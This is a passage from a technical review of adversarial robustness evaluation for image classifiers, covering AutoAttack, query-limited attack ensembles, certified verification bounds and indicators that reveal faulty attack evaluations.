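- Square Attack, a random search without gradients, with up to 5,000 queries

Each run of the three gradient attacks takes 100 steps. The user sets only the norm and ε. The nine targets are the wrong classes that score highest on the original image, so they include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

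These are the robust accuracies of three CIFAR-10 defences under each member attack and under the combination. The first two defences use ε = 8/255 and the third uses ε = 0.031.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Boundary attack | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and others, 2019 | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
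| Wang and Zhang, 2019 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Xiao and others, 2020 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On the first defence, the other three attacks together broke only one of the 10,000 images that targeted Auto-PGD had missed. On the second, the combination broke 217 more images than the best single attack. On the third, the boundary attack found no adversarial examples and the attack without gradients did best, which suggests that this defence's gradients are misleading. Targeted Auto-PGD was the safest single choice across the deterministic models. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on at least one model.

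Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. For the remaining model, it was 0.03 points higher than the original figure, which came from 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Some of the original papers had tested only a subset of the images, so differences of a point or two may be sampling error.

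For classifiers with random outputs, Croce and Hein average over five runs and use, for each image, the attack that does best on average.

### The attack frontier and query-limited ensembles

AutoAttack always consists of the same four attacks, and a low success rate doesn't show how much a larger set would have raised it. In their July 2026 paper, Scionis and colleagues start with a large pool of attacks and measure how much a smaller selection loses.

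The pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, among them σ-zero, DDN, FMN, PDPGD and a new version of Auto-PGD that adjusts ε during the run using a rule from FMN. Each attack runs for 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. It runs again for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes and, if it supports restarts, from five random starts. The attack frontier is the curve of the smallest distance any run found for each image. It serves the same purpose as the best-known distances in AttackBench.

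Running the whole pool on every new model would be expensive, so Scionis and colleagues look for a cheap combination that gets close to the frontier. They limit the total number of queries per image and decide how many of them each attack should get. An exhaustive search is impossible, and they build the combination greedily:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. For every attack and every larger allowance, in steps of 100 queries, compute the rise in the average optimality score and divide it by the number of added queries.
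3. Apply the change with the highest gain per query.
4. Repeat until no change fits the limit or improves the score.

For example, a run that adds 0.5 to the score in 100 queries comes before one that adds 0.8 in 200, because it adds 0.005 per query rather than 0.004. With a limit of 4,000 queries under ℓ∞, the procedure allocated 800 to FMN and 3,200 to the new Auto-PGD, more than half of them for restarts. The 8,000-query and 12,000-query combinations extend the 4,000-query one, so a user can start with the smallest and continue later.

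Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The two groups' average scores differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the selection doesn't seem to depend much on the models used to make it.

AutoAttack gives a result for one ε, whereas the optimality score needs a whole curve. For the comparison, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. They also compared robust accuracy at the usual budget for each norm, for instance 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results on the 13 test models for the combination with 12,000 queries:

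| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean optimality, AutoAttack | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Mean optimality, new combination | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Models where it matches or beats AutoAttack on the whole curve | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Models where it matches or beats AutoAttack at the usual ε | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Mean robust accuracy at the usual ε, compared with AutoAttack | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

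The advantage under ℓ2 is clear on both measures. Under ℓ∞ it depends on the measure, and all the differences are small. With 1,000 images, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is two images. The straight lines between points may also make AutoAttack look slightly weaker than it is, because where a curve falls steeply and then flattens, a line between two of its points lies above it.

The query counts are also hard to compare. At the usual ε, AutoAttack needed between 192 and 6,691 queries under ℓ∞, depending on the model, because images that one of its attacks breaks don't go on to the next. The new combination uses 12,000 queries on every image but produces the whole curve. AutoAttack uses fewer queries and is slightly stronger for measuring ℓ∞ robust accuracy at 8/255 alone, but it would have to run again at every budget to produce a curve.

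The pool contains only attacks that use the model's gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure those gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such defences, and of AutoAttack's members, Square Attack mattered most against the third defence in the earlier table.

### Rankings of defences that change with ε

If the curves of two models cross, which one is more robust depends on the budget. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15, under the same white-box attacks. But this reversal may matter little in practice, because a budget of 0.15 lets every pixel change by up to 38 steps out of 255, and Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

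Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences at ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all 10 moved by at least two.

Some changes in the ranking are unavoidable. At ε = 0 models are ranked by clean accuracy, which adversarial training often lowers, and at very large budgets all the accuracies are near zero, so the order depends on a few images. Pairs of models that change places just beyond the usual budget are more informative. Scionis and colleagues show one such pair under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and under ℓ∞ they observed only one, on ImageNet, so the usual ℓ∞ ranking seems fairly stable for somewhat larger budgets.

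To rank defences without choosing an ε, they propose the Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they take the largest distance that any of the defences achieved against the 12,000-query combination. The curve of these distances is the defence frontier, and the index divides a model's area by the area under the frontier. Both areas extend to the point where the frontier reaches zero, so no distance exceeds the limit, and the index is simply

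(mean distance of the model)/(mean of the largest distances).

Suppose defence P has distances of 1 and 4 on two images, and defence Q has distances of 2 and 2. The largest distance is 2 on the first image and 4 on the second, with a mean of 3. Dividing each defence's mean distance by 3 gives P a score of 2.5/3 = 0.83 and Q a score of 2/3 = 0.67. But at ε = 1.5, Q classifies both images correctly and P only one. The index ranks P higher because its second image withstands large perturbations, but Q is the better choice for someone who expects only small ones.

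The index also shows how little robustness carries over between norms. These are the scores of five CIFAR-10 models:

| Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 72.2% | 17.3% | 19.9% | 13.5% |
| ℓ1 | 63.4% | 81.9% | 73.9% | 43.3% |
| ℓ2 | 50.1% | 64.1% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 36.0% | 25.5% | 54.2% | 87.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together | 64.6% | 60.0% | 60.4% | 45.6% |

The first four models each rank first in the norm they were trained for. The ℓ∞ model ranks in the bottom half for the other three norms, so a leaderboard for ℓ∞ alone would mislead readers about its general robustness. The model trained against three norms has the most even scores but doesn't rank first in any norm. The networks differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training norm.

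Like AttackBench's score, the index depends on the pool. A new defence that is very robust on some images raises the frontier and lowers every other model's score. It doesn't change the order of the existing models, because their scores are all divided by the same number. Scionis and colleagues fix the pool so that published scores stay comparable.

An evaluator can save queries when comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new defence's accuracy curve after 4,000 queries is already below the old one's after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new defence early, because further queries can only lower its curve. This is safe as long as the 12,000-query curve is close to the old defence's true curve. If the old defence obscures its gradients, its true curve may be far lower, and the evaluator could reject the better model.

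### One standard budget or the whole curve

RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard of robust models, ranks them by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at one ε per norm. Scionis and colleagues object that this ε is arbitrary and that the ranking can differ at other budgets. Accuracy at a single budget also can't separate models that all score zero there, as the first two rows of Dong and colleagues' results showed. It can also hide a faulty attack, because 50% accuracy at 8/255 looks the same whether accuracy would fall to zero at larger budgets or level off at 40%. Developers who know the budget in advance can train for it and neglect other budgets.

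There are still good reasons to use a standard budget. When a defence claims robustness up to a stated ε, others can refute the claim, but only with an attack that stays within that ε. Croce and Hein argue that the field needed a test that requires no tuning and doesn't depend on who runs it. Their re-evaluation supports this, since the large drops they found in robust accuracy were all at the budgets the original papers had chosen. The errors in those papers came from weak attacks. Plotting a curve with the same attacks would have repeated the errors at every ε, although a curve that levelled off might have raised suspicion.

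An evaluator who has the distances can draw the curve and mark the standard budget on it without extra work. Leaderboards need one number per model, and the disagreement is about which number to use. Robust accuracy at 8/255 considers only one budget, while the area under the curve weights all budgets up to the limit equally, including those so large that people can no longer recognise the image. Someone who knows which perturbations to expect could weight the budgets accordingly, but for most image classifiers nobody knows this.

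## What a failed attack does and does not show

If an attack returns a feasible image that the classifier mislabels, the image proves that an adversarial example exists, and anyone can confirm the mislabeling with one forward pass. A failed attack shows only that this attack, with this loss, step size and number of steps, found no adversarial example.

### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

Let R*(ε) be the true robust accuracy, meaning the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly at every point of their feasible sets. Let R(ε) be the robust accuracy measured with some attack. An attack can't find an error where there is none, so every input that counts towards R* also counts towards R, and

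R*(ε) ≤ R(ε).

A stronger attack lowers the measured robust accuracy R but does not change the true value R*. The gap between them can be as large as 100 percentage points. In the two-pixel example, FGSM fails at every ε, although adversarial examples exist from ε = 0.068 upwards. On a test set containing only that image, FGSM would give a robust accuracy of 100% at ε = 0.1, although the true value is 0%.

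The inequality R ≥ R* holds for the inputs tested, and applying the result to other inputs introduces sampling error. The inequality also requires that the successes are genuine. R can drop below R* if an evaluator counts as successes points outside the feasible set or errors that a randomized classifier makes by chance.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) shows that for networks of rectified linear units, deciding whether an adversarial example exists within ε is NP-complete, and deciding whether none exists is coNP-complete. When an attack succeeds, the image it finds is a short proof that an adversarial example exists. Nobody knows a similarly short kind of proof of robustness that works for every network, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may still be easy to attack or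 to verify.

### Certified lower bounds

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example lies within ε of an input. The share of test inputs for which it succeeds is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. Suppose an attack leaves 540 of 1,000 inputs correctly classified, and a verifier succeeds on 420 of those. The true robust accuracy is then between 42% and 54%, and the other 120 inputs remain undecided.

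A complete verifier decides every case if it has enough time. According to *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), the verifier Reluplex either reports that no adversarial example exists within the given distance or returns one. Repeating the test with smaller distances leads to the closest adversarial example, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls the "ground truth" example.

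Other complete verifiers translate the network into a mixed-integer program, which is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a rectified linear unit has input a, output r = max(a, 0), and known limits l < 0 < u on a. With a variable b that must be 0 or 1, the constraints are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ a, r ≤ u·b, r ≤ a − l(1 − b).

The constraints force r = a if b = 1 and r = 0 if b = 0. Adding the limits on the input and the condition that the label is wrong gives a program that has a solution exactly when an adversarial example exists. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) points out that most solvers also accept an objective, so the same program can minimise the distance from x and return the exact minimum d*. The program is hard to solve because n undecided units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones.

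Incomplete verifiers save time by relaxing the constraints. If b may take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes easy to solve but also allows outputs that the network can't produce. With l = −1, u = 1 and a = 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow anything up to 0.5. If the relaxed program has no solution, the input is certainly robust, but if it has one, the solution may be an artefact of the relaxation and the result is inconclusive.

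These errors accumulate from layer to layer. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared the lower bounds from several incomplete verifiers with exact distances on small MNIST networks. The gap was significant in every case and grew with the depth of the network. The exact method was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, but still far too slow for large networks.

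Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs of robustness where possible, but note that in 2019 most methods for producing them worked only on networks designed for those methods. Each proof also covers only the specific inputs that were checked.

### How close do attacks come to the exact distance?

Marro and Lombardi ran seven heuristic attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and kept the smallest distance found for each input. On average, this distance was 2.04% to 4.65% larger than the exact minimum, depending on the setting.

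An error of this size has little effect on most robust accuracies. If an attack overestimates every distance by 3%, it gives the wrong answer at ε = 0.1 only for inputs whose true distance is between about 0.097 and 0.1. An average of 3% could also come from a few large errors, for instance 97 exact distances and three that are double the true value. That seems unlikely here, because the attack distances predicted the exact ones with an average R² above 0.99.

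The result is encouraging, but it applies to a pool of seven attacks on networks small enough for an exact solver, and one attack alone would do worse. For large networks, nobody has exact distances for comparison, and the best-known distances in AttackBench are only what Cinà and colleagues call an empirical envelope.

### Is projected gradient descent the strongest first-order attack?

A first-order attack uses only the values and gradients of a loss. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, define the ideal attack as the exact maximiser of the loss within the ball of allowed perturbations, then study a point that follows the gradient continuously. Away from the edge of the ball, the loss at this point rises at the rate ‖∇ₓL‖₂², so it never falls, but theory guarantees only that the point ends up where the gradient is zero. That may be a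 local maximum below the highest loss in the ball, or a saddle point from which the loss still rises in some direction.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* argues that in practice projected gradient descent does much better than this. For a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, the researchers started the attack from 100,000 random points in the ball of radius ε around the original and ran it until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image were tightly concentrated, with no outliers. The points where the attack ended lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, so it seemed to have found many different peaks of nearly equal height.

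The researchers conjecture from this that no attack using only input gradients will find significantly higher peaks, though they acknowledge that isolated, much higher peaks may exist. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists projected gradient descent would resist all first-order attacks. They compare this with cryptography, which defends against attackers with limited computing power rather than every conceivable attacker.

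The random starts are weaker evidence for the conjecture than they may appear. If none of 100,000 starts leads to a higher peak, the chance that a random start leads to one is probably below 3 in 100,000. But in high dimensions, a random start can have an even smaller chance of landing in a region that spans most of the search space in every dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the box that covers the middle 99% of each value's allowed interval contains only 0.99^3,072 ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the ℓ∞ ball's volume, so a random start would almost never land in it.

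The paper's own MNIST results at ε = 0.3 show that extra effort still pays:

| Steps | Restarts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

This is compatible with concentrated losses, because a small difference in loss decides the label of an image close to the decision boundary. But it means that a single run, even a well-behaved one, overstated this network's robustness by at least 3.9 points.

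On the paper's CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack later lowered robust accuracy by less than two points from the 20-step result, so the original attack was close to the best known. But on other networks, first-order attacks can give very different results. For the 2019 defence by Wang and Zhang, Auto-PGD's results with cross-entropy and with the targeted DLR loss differed by about 40 points.

That gap doesn't strictly refute the conjecture, which is about the height of one loss's peaks. It does show that we can't infer from the absence of higher peaks that there are no more adversarial examples. The conjecture also looks doubtful in places, since Auto-PGD reached higher cross-entropy than fixed-step runs on all four networks in Croce and Hein's comparison.

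A defence that resists first-order attacks may still fail against simpler ones. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better than every gradient attack against k-winners-take-all, a 2020 defence by Xiao and others. Carlini and colleagues warn that after adversarial training, the attack used in training is probably no longer the strongest one against the network.

### Six kinds of failure and their indicators

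An attack may fail because it is faulty. Pintor and colleagues list six ways a gradient attack can go wrong and give an automatic test for each, which they call an indicator of attack failure.

| Failure | The indicator fires if | General remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | the input gradient is zero or can't be computed | approximate the derivative of the faulty component |
| Stochastic gradients | the loss varies by 10% or more around x | average the loss over random choices or nearby points |
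| Implementation error | the returned point fails but an earlier one succeeded | return the best point |
| Attack not converged | the last ten steps brought 1% or more of the total improvement | change the step size or the number of steps |
| Attack not adapted to the defence | the point fools the surrogate but not the target | include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unreachable misclassification | the attack fails even with no limit on ε | change the loss |

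The indicator for stochastic gradients draws s points close to x. If L_0 is the loss at x and L_i the loss at the i-th point, it computes

V(x) = min( (1/s) · sum over i of |(L_0 − L_i)/L_0|, 1 )

and fires if V(x) ≥ 0.1. Pintor and colleagues use s = 100 and a radius of 0.001. (Their text describes an ℓ2 ball of that radius, but their pseudo-code changes each pixel separately by up to 0.0005. On a CIFAR-10 image the latter gives a typical ℓ2 distance of 0.016, sixteen times the stated radius.)

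The 10% threshold easily separates the tested models, whose average V was 0.41 for k-winners-take-all, 1.00 for random input transformations, and below 0.04 for all the others. Pintor and colleagues chose a low threshold because they consider a missed fault much worse than a false alarm. A false alarm can occur when L_0 is tiny. If the loss is 0.001 at x and 0.0012 at every nearby point, V is 0.2 and the indicator fires, even though the true class's probability has changed by only 0.02 percentage points.

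The evaluator computes the two gradient indicators on ten inputs before the attack, because attacking the whole test set is pointless if the gradients are unusable. It computes the next three indicators after the attack. If the attack still fails and none of those three is positive, the evaluator runs the unbounded attack, again on ten inputs. In the tests on ten inputs, a positive result on one input is enough to report the failure.

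### Re-evaluated defences

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 inputs each, fixed what the indicators pointed to, and attacked again:

| Defence | Indicators that fired at first | Original attack | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | gradients unavailable, unbounded failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | unstable loss, silent success, not converged, unbounded failure | 67% | 9% |
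| Random input transformations | unstable loss, silent success, not converged | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | not converged, unbounded failure | 48% | 0% |
| Adversarial-image detector | not converged, unbounded failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | gradients unavailable, then transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | not converged, unbounded failure | 75% | 3% |

Defensive distillation causes vanishing gradients, which an attack can avoid by computing the loss from the logits. Using a better algorithm without changing the loss didn't help. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 99%, above the original figure, while Auto-PGD on the DLR loss reduced it to 0%.

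(The paper gives the budget for this MNIST test as 0.3 in one place and 0.5 in another. At 0.5, where every image can become the same grey, a robust accuracy of 95% would have been impossible.)

The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs of each layer. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs those are, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is a poor guide to the loss at nearby points. Robust accuracy was 35% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 28% with the DLR loss. It was 9% after the fixes to the attack, but two indicators of attack failure still fired, so even that figure may be too high.

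Pintor and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Robust accuracy was 0% on the undefended network and 48% on the adversarially trained one. No indicator was triggered in either case, so an attack can fail on about half the images without triggering any of them.

The test is still limited. Pintor and colleagues picked most of the defences because others had already shown that their evaluations were wrong, and they set the thresholds on the same models. The results show that the indicators detect known faults, but not how often they would miss unfamiliar ones. Pintor and colleagues say that triggering none of the six indicators doesn't prove robustness, just as passing every test doesn't prove that software has no bugs. Deep neural rejection is the most persuasive case, because nobody had previously reported a fault in its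 evaluation.

### Sanity checks

Carlini and colleagues had earlier proposed checks that need no special software, only more runs of the attack. Most compare two attacks, one of which should, in principle, do at least as well as the other.

| Expected result | What a violation suggests |
|---|---|
| An iterative attack succeeds at least as often as a single step | a step size that is too large, or an error in the loop |
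| Success never falls as ε grows | an attack that gets stuck or overshoots |
| Accuracy drops to chance or below at very large ε | a fault that affects every budget |
| Success reaches 100% with no limit on ε | an attack that can't find errors known to exist |
| Twice as many steps bring no more successes | too few steps, if they do |
| White-box attacks beat transfer, gradient-free and random-noise attacks | uninformative gradients |
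| The attack succeeds once a random defence uses fixed random choices | a fault unrelated to the randomness |
| The attack succeeds on the same network without the defence | some other component that blocks the attack |

For the second row, Carlini and colleagues ask for success to rise strictly, which is impossible once it has reached 100%. The larger ball contains the smaller one, so the only necessary condition is that success doesn't fall.

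A violation therefore proves that an attack missed an adversarial example, and usually supplies that example. Suppose an attack breaks inputs 1 to 50 at 4/255 and inputs 31 to 100 at 8/255. The total rises from 50 to 70, as expected with a larger budget. But the attack failed on the first 30 inputs at 8/255, even though the adversarial examples it found for them at 4/255 are also valid at 8/255. Counting these raises the successes at 8/255 from 70 to 100. Checking individual inputs can thus reveal faults that the totals hide, including in comparisons between gradient and gradient-free attacks.

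*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a violation of this kind in classifiers for voting data. Under Auto-PGD, the results for one network, VGG-16, did not change monotonically as ε increased. Two other networks produced gradients of zero. The networks were often so confident that their two output probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, and the paper traces the problem to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. A modified DLR loss solved it. (The usual untargeted version needs at least three classes.)

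The RobustBench leaderboard automates one of the checks by flagging an evaluation if Square Attack finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks do. Pintor and colleagues object that a gradient-free search takes a lot of computation and can also fail, in which case RobustBench does not flag the evaluation.

Passing every check on the list by Carlini and colleagues does not prove that a defence is robust. They call the list neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect that some useless defences would pass it while some of the strongest defences of the time did not meet every item.

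### What an unbounded attack's failure means

Both papers treat the failure of an unbounded attack as a sign that something is wrong. The failure certainly means that the attack missed an error somewhere in the box [0,1]^d, unless the classifier gives every image the same label.

An attack that fails at ε = 1 doesn't necessarily fail at a smaller ε. In an earlier example, FGSM succeeded only for ε between about 0.14 and 0.36, and it failed at ε = 1 only because its step grows with ε. Auto-PGD's first step is 2ε, so at ε = 1 it moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to 0 or 1. The resulting image is unlike anything in the training data, and the gradient there may be of little use to the attack.

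This matters for the six published robust models on which Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD at 8/255. The unbounded attack failed on some inputs for all six, and no other indicator fired. The table gives the number of failures among ten inputs and the robust accuracy on 100:

| Model | Cross-entropy | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Stutz and others | 10 of 10, 90% | 10 of 10, 90% |
| Carmon and others | 4 of 10, 59% | 3 of 10, 55% |
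| Sehwag and others | 4 of 10, 62% | 4 of 10, 57% |
| Wu and others | 4 of 10, 62% | 3 of 10, 59% |
| Ding and others | 2 of 10, 47% | 2 of 10, 49% |
| Rebuffi and others | 4 of 10, 64% | 5 of 10, 65% |

Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. Other results make it possible to test this for three of them.

The alarm was probably right for the confidence-calibrated network (CCAT) by Stutz and others, discussed earlier. An attack designed for this network often fooled it at only 3/255, so a robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255 isn't credible.

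The warning about Carmon and others' model appears to be a false alarm as far as robust accuracy is concerned. AutoAttack found about the same robust accuracy on the full test set, and its four attacks combined did barely better than the best one alone. A hidden fault could still exist, but four quite different attacks would all have to share it.

MMA training, the defence by Ding and others, had the fewest failures. Yet in the figures from Yu and colleagues, a single attack on cross-entropy overstated its robustness by about eight points compared with AutoAttack. The number of failures therefore doesn't measure how wrong the robust accuracy is, although ten inputs are too few to distinguish two failures from four.

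The choice of attack may explain some of the unbounded failures. On the adversarially trained control, plain projected gradient descent with steps of 0.03 triggered no unbounded failure. Running the same attack on the six models would show whether their losses or Auto-PGD's very large steps caused the failures. The unbounded check can also miss a problem, as it did for the JPEG defence, whose robust accuracy was more than 70 points too high. An unbounded failure is a good reason to try another loss or step size within the budget, and the results of those attacks should determine whether the bounded result is accepted.

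### Automatic detection in 2026

*Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, screens models for misleading gradients by combining three signals. They are the gap between white-box and black-box attacks, a robustness score called RDI, and the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures whether the attack has converged. For an ℓ∞ budget, with g the gradient at the final point and δ the perturbation, FOSC is

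ε‖g‖₁ − g·δ.

The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) measures how much further the loss would rise, according to a linear approximation, with the best move within the ball. It is zero when no such move helps, but also when the gradient has vanished, so an attack that has failed completely can get a perfect score. An evaluator who relies on FOSC needs another signal to tell the two cases apart.

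*Auto-ART* reports that the combination beats any single signal and detects misleading gradients in "92% of flagged configurations". This appears to mean that 92% of the alarms were justified. The figure doesn't give the share of faulty evaluations that raised no alarm, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to trust a model that passed. The RDI ranking of models agreed fairly well with AutoAttack's, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.82.

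In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) asks whether an attack's path shows how robust a model is. He trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, some normally and others against projected gradient descent at ε = 0.1 or 0.2. For 3,000 correctly classified images per model, he recorded the loss at each of 20 attack steps, the angle between successive gradients, and the step at which the predicted label first changed.

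The loss curves and gradient angles looked similar for adversarially trained models with substantially different robust accuracies. The step of the first error separated the models better, as expected, because the share of images with no error by the last step is itself a measure of robust accuracy. The study covers only one small architecture, so it can't establish whether the same is true of larger networks. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about smooth loss curves that level off, which are part of the evidence for the first-order conjecture. Such a curve shows that the attack has stopped making progress, but it looks much the same whether or not there is a misclassified point elsewhere in the ball.
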